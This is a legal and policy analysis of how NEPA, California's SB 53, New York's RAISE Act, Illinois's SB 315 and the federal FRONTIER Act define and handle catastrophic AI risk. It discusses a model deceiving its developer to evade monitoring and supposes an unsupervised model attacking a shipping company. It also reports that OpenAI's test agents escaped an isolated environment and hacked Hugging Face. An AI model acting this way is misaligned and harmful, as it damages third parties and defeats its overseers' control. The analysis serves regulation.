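- Bureaus may combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project, and may borrow exclusions from other agencies.
- Where information is missing and costly to obtain, a bureau may note the gap and carry on.
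- Bureaus don't have to publish a draft for comment. Interior lists several cases in which they have done so anyway, but Reclamation's memo reserves extra comment periods for "limited cases" or those with the applicant's support.

Interior kept one of the older safeguards, which bars a bureau from using a categorical exclusion for a project whose effects are highly uncertain and potentially significant, or that carries unique or unknown environmental risks.

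### When an AI data centre needs a review

Most of the approvals a data centre needs come from county planning boards, state regulators or local utilities, which NEPA does not bind. NEPA requires a review only when a federal agency has a decision to make and enough control over the outcome, usually because the project needs a federal permit, land or funding.

A developer that wants to fill a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Corps must comply with NEPA before granting it. Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974, so an air permit for gas turbines that power a company's site does not trigger NEPA. Leasing federal land or running a power line across it requires a federal decision, which is subject to NEPA. Federal grants and loans trigger NEPA only if the agency keeps real control over how the recipient uses the money.

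President Trump's Executive Order 14318, signed on July 23, 2025, changed how agencies apply these tests to AI. It covers large AI data centres, broadly those that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and the power equipment that serves them. Agencies had to list existing categorical exclusions that could speed up construction, and CEQ was to help them create new ones. If federal money pays for less than half of a project, agencies are to presume that the government lacks substantial control over it. A $400 million grant towards a $1 billion campus would therefore not normally lead to a review.

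Trump also told the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer federal sites for data centres. Leasing a site is a federal decision, so this makes NEPA apply to more data centres, though the new exclusions may make many of the reviews very short.

How the federal government is involved also determines how much of a data centre a review covers. Suppose a company builds a campus on private land and needs an Interior bureau's approval to run a power line across five miles of federal desert. The bureau must consider what the pylons would do to the desert, but it could reasonably treat the campus as a separate private project and ignore the groundwater its cooling system would use. Opponents could answer that the line only serves the campus, so the two are really one project, like the ski resort and the homes next door. A court would probably defer to the bureau whichever view it took.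 If the company instead leased federal land for the campus, the campus would be the project, and the bureau would have to consider its water use.

### Whether a model counts as an effect of the building

An EIS on a data centre where a company will train a frontier model would cover electricity, water, land, noise and air pollution, because training the model is part of operating the building. Under current law, it almost certainly would not have to cover what the model does after release.

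The railway is a close parallel to a data centre built to train an AI model. The Court held that the Board could ignore what happened to the oil at the other end of the line, even though the railway was meant to carry it. That holding weakens the argument that an agency should count a model's effects because the data centre is built to produce it. Like the oil, a trained model leaves the site the agency approved, and other people then decide how to use it, often in buildings that no federal agency has reviewed.

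The agency's limited authority leads to the same result, because an official who issues a wetland permit can't forbid the release of a model. Neither Kavanaugh nor Sotomayor would therefore require a study of that release. The parallel with rail is weaker in one respect, because a data centre is not a common carrier and its owner can turn customers away.

The case is harder when the federal government is the landlord. If the Department of Energy leased one of its own sites, it could perhaps set lease conditions on the models trained there. On Sotomayor's reasoning, that power would strengthen the argument that the department had to consider those models. The argument would be stronger still if the government paid for the training and planned the model's use, since the project would then resemble the breeder reactor programme of the 1970s.

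Even then, most of the effects people worry about from frontier AI would fail the physical test from the Three Mile Island case. A bookkeeper replaced by software, for example, does not lose her job because of a change in the physical environment, such as a data centre lowering the water table. Interior's handbook lists economic effects and effects on "the quality of life of the American people" among the things that can make a project significant, but the department uses that list to evaluate environmental effects, and it can't remove a limit that the Supreme Court found in the statute. A harm caused through a physical change, such as the release of a pathogen that a model helped somebody make, would come closer to passing, though the agency could still reply that the release was a separate act by a third party.

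Timing is also a problem, because a data centre can outlast several generations of models, and the models that will run in it may not have been designed when the agency approves the building. The agency would have to predict the effects of those models without knowing what they will be or who will use them. It is still free to try if the analysis would help it decide about the building.

### Senator Markey's bill

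On June 9, 2026, U.S. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and four colleagues introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, which went to the Committee on Environment and Public Works. The bill would measure AI's environmental effects whether or not a site needs federal approval. It defines an AI data centre as a facility, or a group of connected ones, that runs AI at scale and can draw more than 50 megawatts. Running at 50 megawatts all year would use roughly as much electricity as 40,000 American homes.

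The Environmental Protection Agency would have one year to study the environmental and energy effects of AI as a whole, with forecasts for the next two, five and ten years. The study would run from the mining of raw materials for computer chips to the disposal of old hardware. It would also cover data centres' water use, their strain on local supplies during extreme weather, and their effect on household energy costs. In their findings, the senators cite Energy Department estimates that data centres' energy demand has tripled in a decade and will double or triple again by 2028.

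The study would bring back much of what the railway ruling allows agencies to leave out. Because it is national, it would add up the effects of many sites, as the cumulative-impact rule once required for a single river. It would also cover how people use AI, including uses that speed up "high-pollution activities" such as fossil fuel extraction. If an oil company used a model to find new wells, the resulting pollution would be within the study's scope, although a review of the building where the model was trained could ignore it. The EPA would also have to look for benefits, such as more efficient energy systems or new materials.

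The bill wouldn't replace a site review, however, because it wouldn't require anyone to finish a study before building or to compare locations. It also covers only the environment and energy, so if an AI model put a million people out of work, the bill would cover effects such as the model's electricity use but not the job losses.

Operators would report to the EPA every year on each data centre's energy and water use, air and water pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The EPA would publish the reports, apart from trade secrets and other confidential business information. If an operator filed nothing within six months of the deadline, the EPA could fine it based on the size of its sites and how late the report was.

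## California's SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk

Senator Markey's bill would have the federal government study AI, whereas SB 53 gives that job to developers and limits it to "catastrophic risk". Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code defines the term in one long sentence that lists three kinds of conduct, followed by three exclusions. New York and Illinois later copied most of the wording, so any uncertainty about a shared phrase now affects all three states.

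### The definition, clause by clause

The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". The text that AGORA reproduces gives no probability, so a developer can't look up whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is material. In practice developers decide this for themselves, because the act requires them to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds usually concern the capabilities themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the July draft of the bill, cites a Google threshold for models that could cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. A developer that finds such a capability infers the risk from it, without having to estimate how many people would die.

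The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must threaten to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. If a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help, the terrorist is the main cause, but the help can still be a material contribution. The words "storage" and "use" cover unreleased models, including ones thieves could steal from the company's servers and ones the company uses in its own research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

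The casualty test is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11 shortens this to "more than 50 deaths" in its opening summary, which makes the test sound much harder to meet than it is. A gas release that put 51 people in intensive care would meet the test even if nobody died, while one that killed exactly 50 people and hurt nobody else would not.

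The act doesn't define "serious injury". A few lines later it uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury" for some of the incidents that developers must report, so a lawyer could argue that serious injury includes psychological harm. Even then, the rest of the definition would exclude most distress.

The $1 billion test covers "tangible or intangible" property, which should include bank deposits, software and customer records as well as buildings. Lost wages are harder to include, since a bookkeeper who loses her job loses income she expected rather than something she owned. Similarly, if an attack closes a retailer's website for a month and costs it $1.2 billion in sales, the lost sales may not count as property because they never took place.

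The words "arising from a single incident" come after the property figure, and on a strict grammatical reading they might apply to property alone. Deaths spread over a year could then add up to more than 50. The committee's September analysis applies the phrase to both, listing casualties and property damage and then explaining that "such harm must arise from a single incident". That reading is very probably right, because the same phrase introduces the list of conduct. If it didn't apply to casualties, any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would count, whatever the model had done.

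The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things, one of which is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is the only item that clearly covers a model that merely helps a person do harm. It does not cover a model that helps someone plan an attack with ordinary explosives, regardless of the number of deaths.

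Another kind of conduct the definition covers is a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Because of the comparison with a human, a court doesn't have to decide whether software can be guilty of a crime. But murder and theft depend on intent, so the court would still have to decide what counts as a model's intent.

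The remaining item is evading the control of the model's developer or user. The act defines neither control nor evasion, and a model can meet this part of the test without committing a crime.

Most accidents fit none of these items. Suppose a hospital group lets a frontier model set drug doses, and one night a fault in the model kills 60 patients. More than 50 people have died in what most people would call a single incident. But the model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and its error would not be murder or assault if a human had made it, because those crimes require more than a mistake. The act's findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", yet the definition covers a malfunction only if it takes the form of a listed act.

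The first of three exclusions covers risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. The other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same information. The exclusion would cover a page that a model repeats from a chemistry textbook, but probably not a workable procedure that it assembles from twenty public papers, because no public source contains the procedure in that form.

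SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used a frontier model to plan a lawful air strike that killed 200 people, the developer would not have had to assess that risk. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign armies, state police or unlawful federal activity. A developer may struggle to apply the exclusion in advance, since it would have to predict whether the government will use its model lawfully.

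Finally, the act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion adds little, because the definition's main sentence already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a developer whose model is a minor part of somebody else's product.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a separate definition, "critical safety incident", for events that developers must report once they have happened. Section 22757.11(d) lists four:

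1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

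A developer may not have to report even a very serious event if nobody is injured. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody had yet been harmed, the company would not have to report the theft under this definition. Only the deception item can apply before anyone is harmed, and it has two conditions of its own.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which must produce a yearly summary from January 1, 2027. The summary will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, and the reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders will mostly depend on the companies to learn which company had which incident.

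### From SB 1047 to the final text

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences.

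Critical harm differed from catastrophic risk in two important ways. Its financial threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's, and its specific examples were followed by a clause covering other grave harms to public safety and security of "comparable severity". A court could have applied that clause to a disaster nobody had thought to list, perhaps the hospital overdoses. The clause would probably not have covered mass unemployment, which is not ordinarily considered a harm to public safety.

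Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting mainly to which models it covered. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then commissioned an expert group to advise on regulating frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report left out AI's effects on labour and the growth of data centres because the governor had asked only about frontier models. It advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond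 what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

SB 53 was meant to put that advice into law. By July 2025 it had a definition close to the final one, but legislators changed it considerably before passing it in September:

| | July 2025 draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting falls in share value |
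| What the harm must arise from | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Reporting of stolen weights | Always | Only after death or bodily injury |
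| Reporting of lost control | After death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only after death or bodily injury |
| Reporting of deception | Whenever it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The lower casualty threshold makes the final definition broader than the draft, but nearly every other change makes it narrower. Halving the threshold probably matters less than the new limits on which conduct counts. The definition now covers an incident with 70 victims but no longer covers a cyberattack in which the model only assists a human.

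### Why the definition is narrow

The committee's September analysis lists about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including the loss of independent audits, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and tighter definitions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The analysis doesn't explain why legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

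Staff also gave reasons of principle. In the July analysis, they wrote that the high threshold means "only the most dire situations are captured". In both analyses, they used the working group's idea of marginal risk to argue that each kind of conduct on the list used to require expert knowledge. A search engine can lead someone to articles about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model can combine their contents and guide the person through the work.

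The marginal-risk argument works well for weapons and fairly well for cyberattacks, but badly for theft by false pretense, because swindlers have never needed much expertise. A model adds scale to swindling, since one agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, and the single-incident rule excludes most harm of that sort. Marginal risk also doesn't explain why the definition leaves out job losses, since a model that can do a bookkeeper's work also goes well beyond what a search engine can do.

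SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of loss of human control but not the risk of workforce displacement. This is also hard to defend on the ground that legislators should act only where they have good evidence. In the committee's own survey, staff followed the International AI Safety Report, a study by nearly 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in describing labour market disruption and market concentration as "systemic risks" of frontier models. They counted workforce displacement among the harms that had already had real effects, and described loss of human control as less established and still scientifically disputed.

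Waiting for evidence is much more dangerous with sudden disasters than with gradual harms. Governments have time to notice a gradual harm in employment figures and respond, while the first engineered pandemic could kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it. That justifies putting sudden disasters first in a developer's assessments, but it is a weaker reason for leaving everything else out, particularly when the developer may see the early signs of a gradual harm long before a government does.

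The historical examples behind SB 53 also fit its definition poorly. The working group defended transparency by citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted lasting harm to society. Both harms build up over decades, and smoking kills people one at a time, so a rule like SB 53's would never have required a cigarette company to assess lung cancer. A defender could reply that the working group used these examples to show why companies should disclose what they know, and left the Legislature to decide which harms to cover.

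Critics can make a similar point about incident reports. The working group recommended reporting systems partly because, in other fields, they collect reports of "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". SB 53's final text mostly limits reports to events that have already hurt someone, so it excludes most near misses, which are often the most useful reports for preventing a disaster.

How broadly a law can safely define catastrophic harm should also depend on how strict its duties are. SB 1047 could have kept a product off the market, so developers had good reason to fear an open-ended phrase like "comparable severity". SB 53's duties are largely procedural, so misreading a vague phrase would have much milder consequences for a developer.

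### Five cases

Suppose a frontier model, running unattended, breaks into a shipping company's network and destroys data and equipment worth $1.2 billion in one night. This cyberattack meets every part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer should have assessed the risk before releasing the model and must report the attack.

If the same attack had done $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. The duty to assess would hardly change, because developers test a model's capabilities rather than the dollar value of the damage it could do, and a model that can do $900 million of damage can presumably do more. The size threshold therefore affects reporting much more than assessment.

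Now suppose a criminal directs the same attack, picking the shipping company, reading the model's plan and approving each step. The damage is the same, but the attack has meaningful human oversight, the model has obeyed its user, and a cyberattack is not one of the listed weapons. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developer to assess this risk or report the attack. The July draft would have covered the attack because the model assisted in it.

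Oddly, close supervision by a criminal takes the harm outside the definition. The best justification is that the police can arrest the criminal, whereas there is nobody so obvious to blame when a model is unsupervised. Cases in between are harder because the act doesn't define how much oversight is meaningful. If the criminal types in the target's name and then leaves the model unattended, for example, a court might well find that no meaningful oversight took place.

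If an agent sends fake invoices to 10,000 small firms and takes $200,000 from each, the losses total $2 billion. As with the swindled pensioners, the harm counts only if a court treats the agent's campaign as one incident. The drafting history makes that less likely, because a court could see that legislators removed wording that covered a whole scheme. Even the July wording would probably not have covered the frauds if many unrelated gangs had committed them.

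If sixty people took their own lives over a year after long conversations with the same chatbot, and their families could show that the conversations contributed, the deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 but would not arise from a single incident. The chatbot's conduct is also not on the definition's list, since California generally treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder. A lawyer for the families might call the chatbot's behaviour a loss of control, which would make even one death reportable, but a model that is too agreeable with a distressed user has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

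Other laws may still apply. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions suits by at least eight states alleging that OpenAI's chatbot harmed children and encouraged some users to hurt themselves. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. California has also passed a law requiring suicide and self-harm protocols for companion chatbots that children use. SB 53's definition of harm does not require developers to look for the pattern before release, but these other laws give the state and families some recourse.

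In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive said he thought it was the first time something so autonomous had done this, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The agents' conduct fits two items on the list, a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evasion of the developer's control. But neither news account reports any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident was not itself a catastrophe in SB 53's sense. OpenAI still had to consider the possibility of a worse incident, because the act requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover risks from models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

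It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to the state. The loss of control would have been reportable if it had injured someone. Under the July draft, damage to Hugging Face's property would also have been enough. The remaining ground for reporting is that the model deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls. Breaking out of a test environment subverts a control, but a model can do that without deceiving its developer. If the model did deceive OpenAI, the exemption for tests would apply only if OpenAI had designed the test to elicit that kind of deception, and the state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

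On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident. According to CBS News, the suit alleges public nuisance, a long-established claim for conduct that endangers the public, and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and said OpenAI's internal culture had made it predictable. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single the company out. Neither legal claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so harm below SB 53's thresholds can still lead to a remedy in court.

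### Proposals to change the act

Newsom had already moved to widen the reporting rules. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, directed a state agency to work with national experts on possible amendments. One would redefine "critical safety incident" to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The request suggests that the governor's office doubted whether the existing definition covered such events.

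The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several of them. They would expand incident reporting and shorten its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53 in 2025. The state would set baseline safety standards, license independent auditors and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

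The California governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, in order to "reduce the risk of catastrophic harm". These proposals would impose much stronger duties than SB 53 does now, but none in either account would make developers assess a new kind of harm, such as lost jobs or false beliefs. The September order does mention sharing AI's economic benefits with affected workers, but as a separate goal for the state, not something for developers to study.

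SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, doesn't appear to widen the list of harms either. It creates a class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations, that developers may choose to hire. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal summary, describes no list of harms in the act. The audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of compliance with SB 53 would therefore use SB 53's definition, though an auditor could choose to examine more.

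SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The November recommendations came from a different agency and are not the first of these reviews. The department could advise the Legislature to cover smaller models or smaller companies, which would partly meet the objection in Newsom's 2024 veto. The reviews don't cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", so any change to those would have to start elsewhere, most likely in a bill. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026.

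## New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act bill

New York first passed a definition of catastrophic risk that was broader than California's in several respects, then adopted California's in March 2026. Illinois adopted it in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, uses it with a few changes.

### New York's first definition

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislators settled the final text of SB 53. The act drew on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed, according to *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

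The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), based its duties on "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". A developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. The first was through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was through the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that, if done by a human, would be a crime under New York's penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

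The definition did not require the harm to arise from a single incident, so the swindled pensioners' combined losses could have passed the threshold. On the natural reading, losses to a thousand unconnected gangs would also have counted if the gangs had all used the same model, because the definition required only that the release of that model had materially enabled the damage.

The developer would have had a defence, because harm inflicted by a human counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. It is easy to foresee that people will use fluent conversational AI for fraud, so a court would probably have focused mostly on whether the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

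Because recklessness was enough, some malfunctions might also have qualified. If a model that set drug doses had killed 120 hospital patients, a lawyer could have argued that a pharmacist who behaved the same way would be guilty of reckless manslaughter. A court would then have had to decide what makes software reckless, which is no easier than deciding what it intends.

The June text was no wider in the kinds of harm it covered. Replacing bookkeepers with software is not a crime, so it could not count as a critical harm, however many lost their jobs. The text was also narrower than SB 53 because it set a higher casualty threshold and did not list a model's escape from human control as a route to harm, although it did require developers to describe how they tested for that.

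The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed all of this and substituted California's definition:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting falls in share value |
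| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Weapons | Creation or use of one, if the developer's model materially enabled the harm | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Unsupervised conduct | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Escape from control | Not listed | Listed |
| Public information and lawful federal activity | No exclusion | Excluded |
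| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendments also narrowed the duty to report. Under the June text, a developer had to report stolen weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have met that test. The amended law uses California's list of incidents, which leaves out most near misses.

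### Governor Hochul's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for the change. She opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) in Route Fifty, a news site that covers state government. She reportedly threatened to replace the whole act with California's law or veto it, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

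New York has an unusual procedure for such standoffs. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original in December 2025. The Senate approved the second bill 58 to 1 in January, and she signed it on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *New York S 8828* (2026).

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won some concessions. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, whereas California allows 15 days. New York also gets a new office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law.

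They lost the ban on unsafe releases and a rule that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing rather than their revenue. Route Fifty describes these as major losses but doesn't mention the harm definition, so legislators may have given up the wider definition without much public dispute.

The sponsors blamed industry. Gounardes said technology and venture capital firms had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us", and Bores said some in the industry were claiming that SB 53 was the ceiling on AI safety. This is one side's account of the negotiation, and Hochul described the result as a national standard. But her opening offer was a text that developers had already heavily influenced in California.

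Developers did have one good reason to dislike the June definition. Like SB 1047's, it came with a ban on unsafe releases, so a company might have had to defend a release against the charge that criminals would use the model for a great many small frauds. New York dropped the ban and the wide definition together, although without the ban the definition would have burdened developers much less.

The new office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency, and it could perhaps use this power to require reports of near misses. It would struggle to require a study of job losses, because its rules must serve the act's purpose, which the legislature's findings describe in terms of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. From 2028, the office's yearly report must include any changes it recommends to the law.

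### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act largely tracks the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, but the auditor's job does not extend to looking for harms that the developer had no duty to look for.

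Each year, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's obligations and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main obligation is again to follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor therefore applies California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the audited duties depend on it.

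Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test whether each new model can help someone make dangerous pathogens, and add safeguards to any model that scores above a set level. The auditor can check that the tests took place, that staff applied the stated level and that the published summary matches the results. Without the audit, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had skipped a test. If the auditor found an internal forecast that the model would let accounting firms cut a third of their staff, the act would not require the auditor to do anything with it. Leaving the forecast unpublished would break no obligation, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

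An audit could still reveal disagreements about the definition. If a developer never tested for mass fraud because it treated each fraudulent call as a separate incident, the auditor might question that reading, and the public might learn of the disagreement. Developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, whose caucus includes the bill's sponsor.

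### The definition in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its subjects ranged from research funding to school curricula, and its rules for frontier developers used the state laws' casualty and damage thresholds, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast.

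The sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds, single-incident rule and exclusions. Most of the changes concern the listed conduct. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to SB 53's list of weapons and requires only "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of "expert-level assistance".

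This would cover some cases that California's law leaves out, such as the attack on a shipping company that a criminal supervises step by step. Under the federal bill, the model's help in building the attack software could count. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and a developer might argue that its model had only written ordinary code.

The phrase "not publicly available" also needs a charitable reading. The exclusion for public information refers to sources other than foundation models, which suggests that the sponsors meant help a person couldn't get elsewhere. On a very literal reading, help from a chatbot open to the public would never count, because anyone can use it.

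The bill requires developers to report a wider range of incidents than California does, including any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack under these rules.

### A test that counts benefits and one kind of risk

More depends on the definition of catastrophic risk in the federal bill than in the state laws. The largest developers, broadly those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization. Besides checking compliance, this organization would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic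 risk.

Unlike a full cost-benefit test, this one weighs benefits against only catastrophic risk. If a model saved companies $10 billion a year in bookkeepers' wages, the assessor could count that as a benefit, but the bookkeepers' loss of the same $10 billion in pay would not count as a catastrophic risk. Likewise, better fraud detection would count as a benefit, but a great many small frauds committed with the model would not count against it. Since the bill doesn't define "benefits", a careful assessor might subtract ordinary harms before making the comparison, but the text doesn't require it.

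The definition would also govern a new emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

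A narrow definition is easier to defend here than in SB 53, because few people would want a cabinet secretary to be able to shut down a company's main product over possible harm to employment. But the bill uses the same definition for emergency orders and published assessments, so the narrow definition also limits what developers have to study.

The bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise but not lower its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. It gives the Under Secretary no similar power over the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding a harm would take another act of Congress.

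### Ceilings and floors

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. A federal rule can be a ceiling, meaning states may not require more, or a floor, meaning they may require more but not less. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set higher ones, and some do.

The June draft would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have left in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the current floor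 for state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

The FRONTIER Act as introduced also sets a ceiling on state law, but over a narrower range of subjects. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing for catastrophic risk, and incident reporting. The clause very likely covers existing laws despite the word "new", because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, published with the bill in July, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

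States would keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that protect children. A public nuisance suit like the one California has brought against OpenAI relies on general law, so it should survive.

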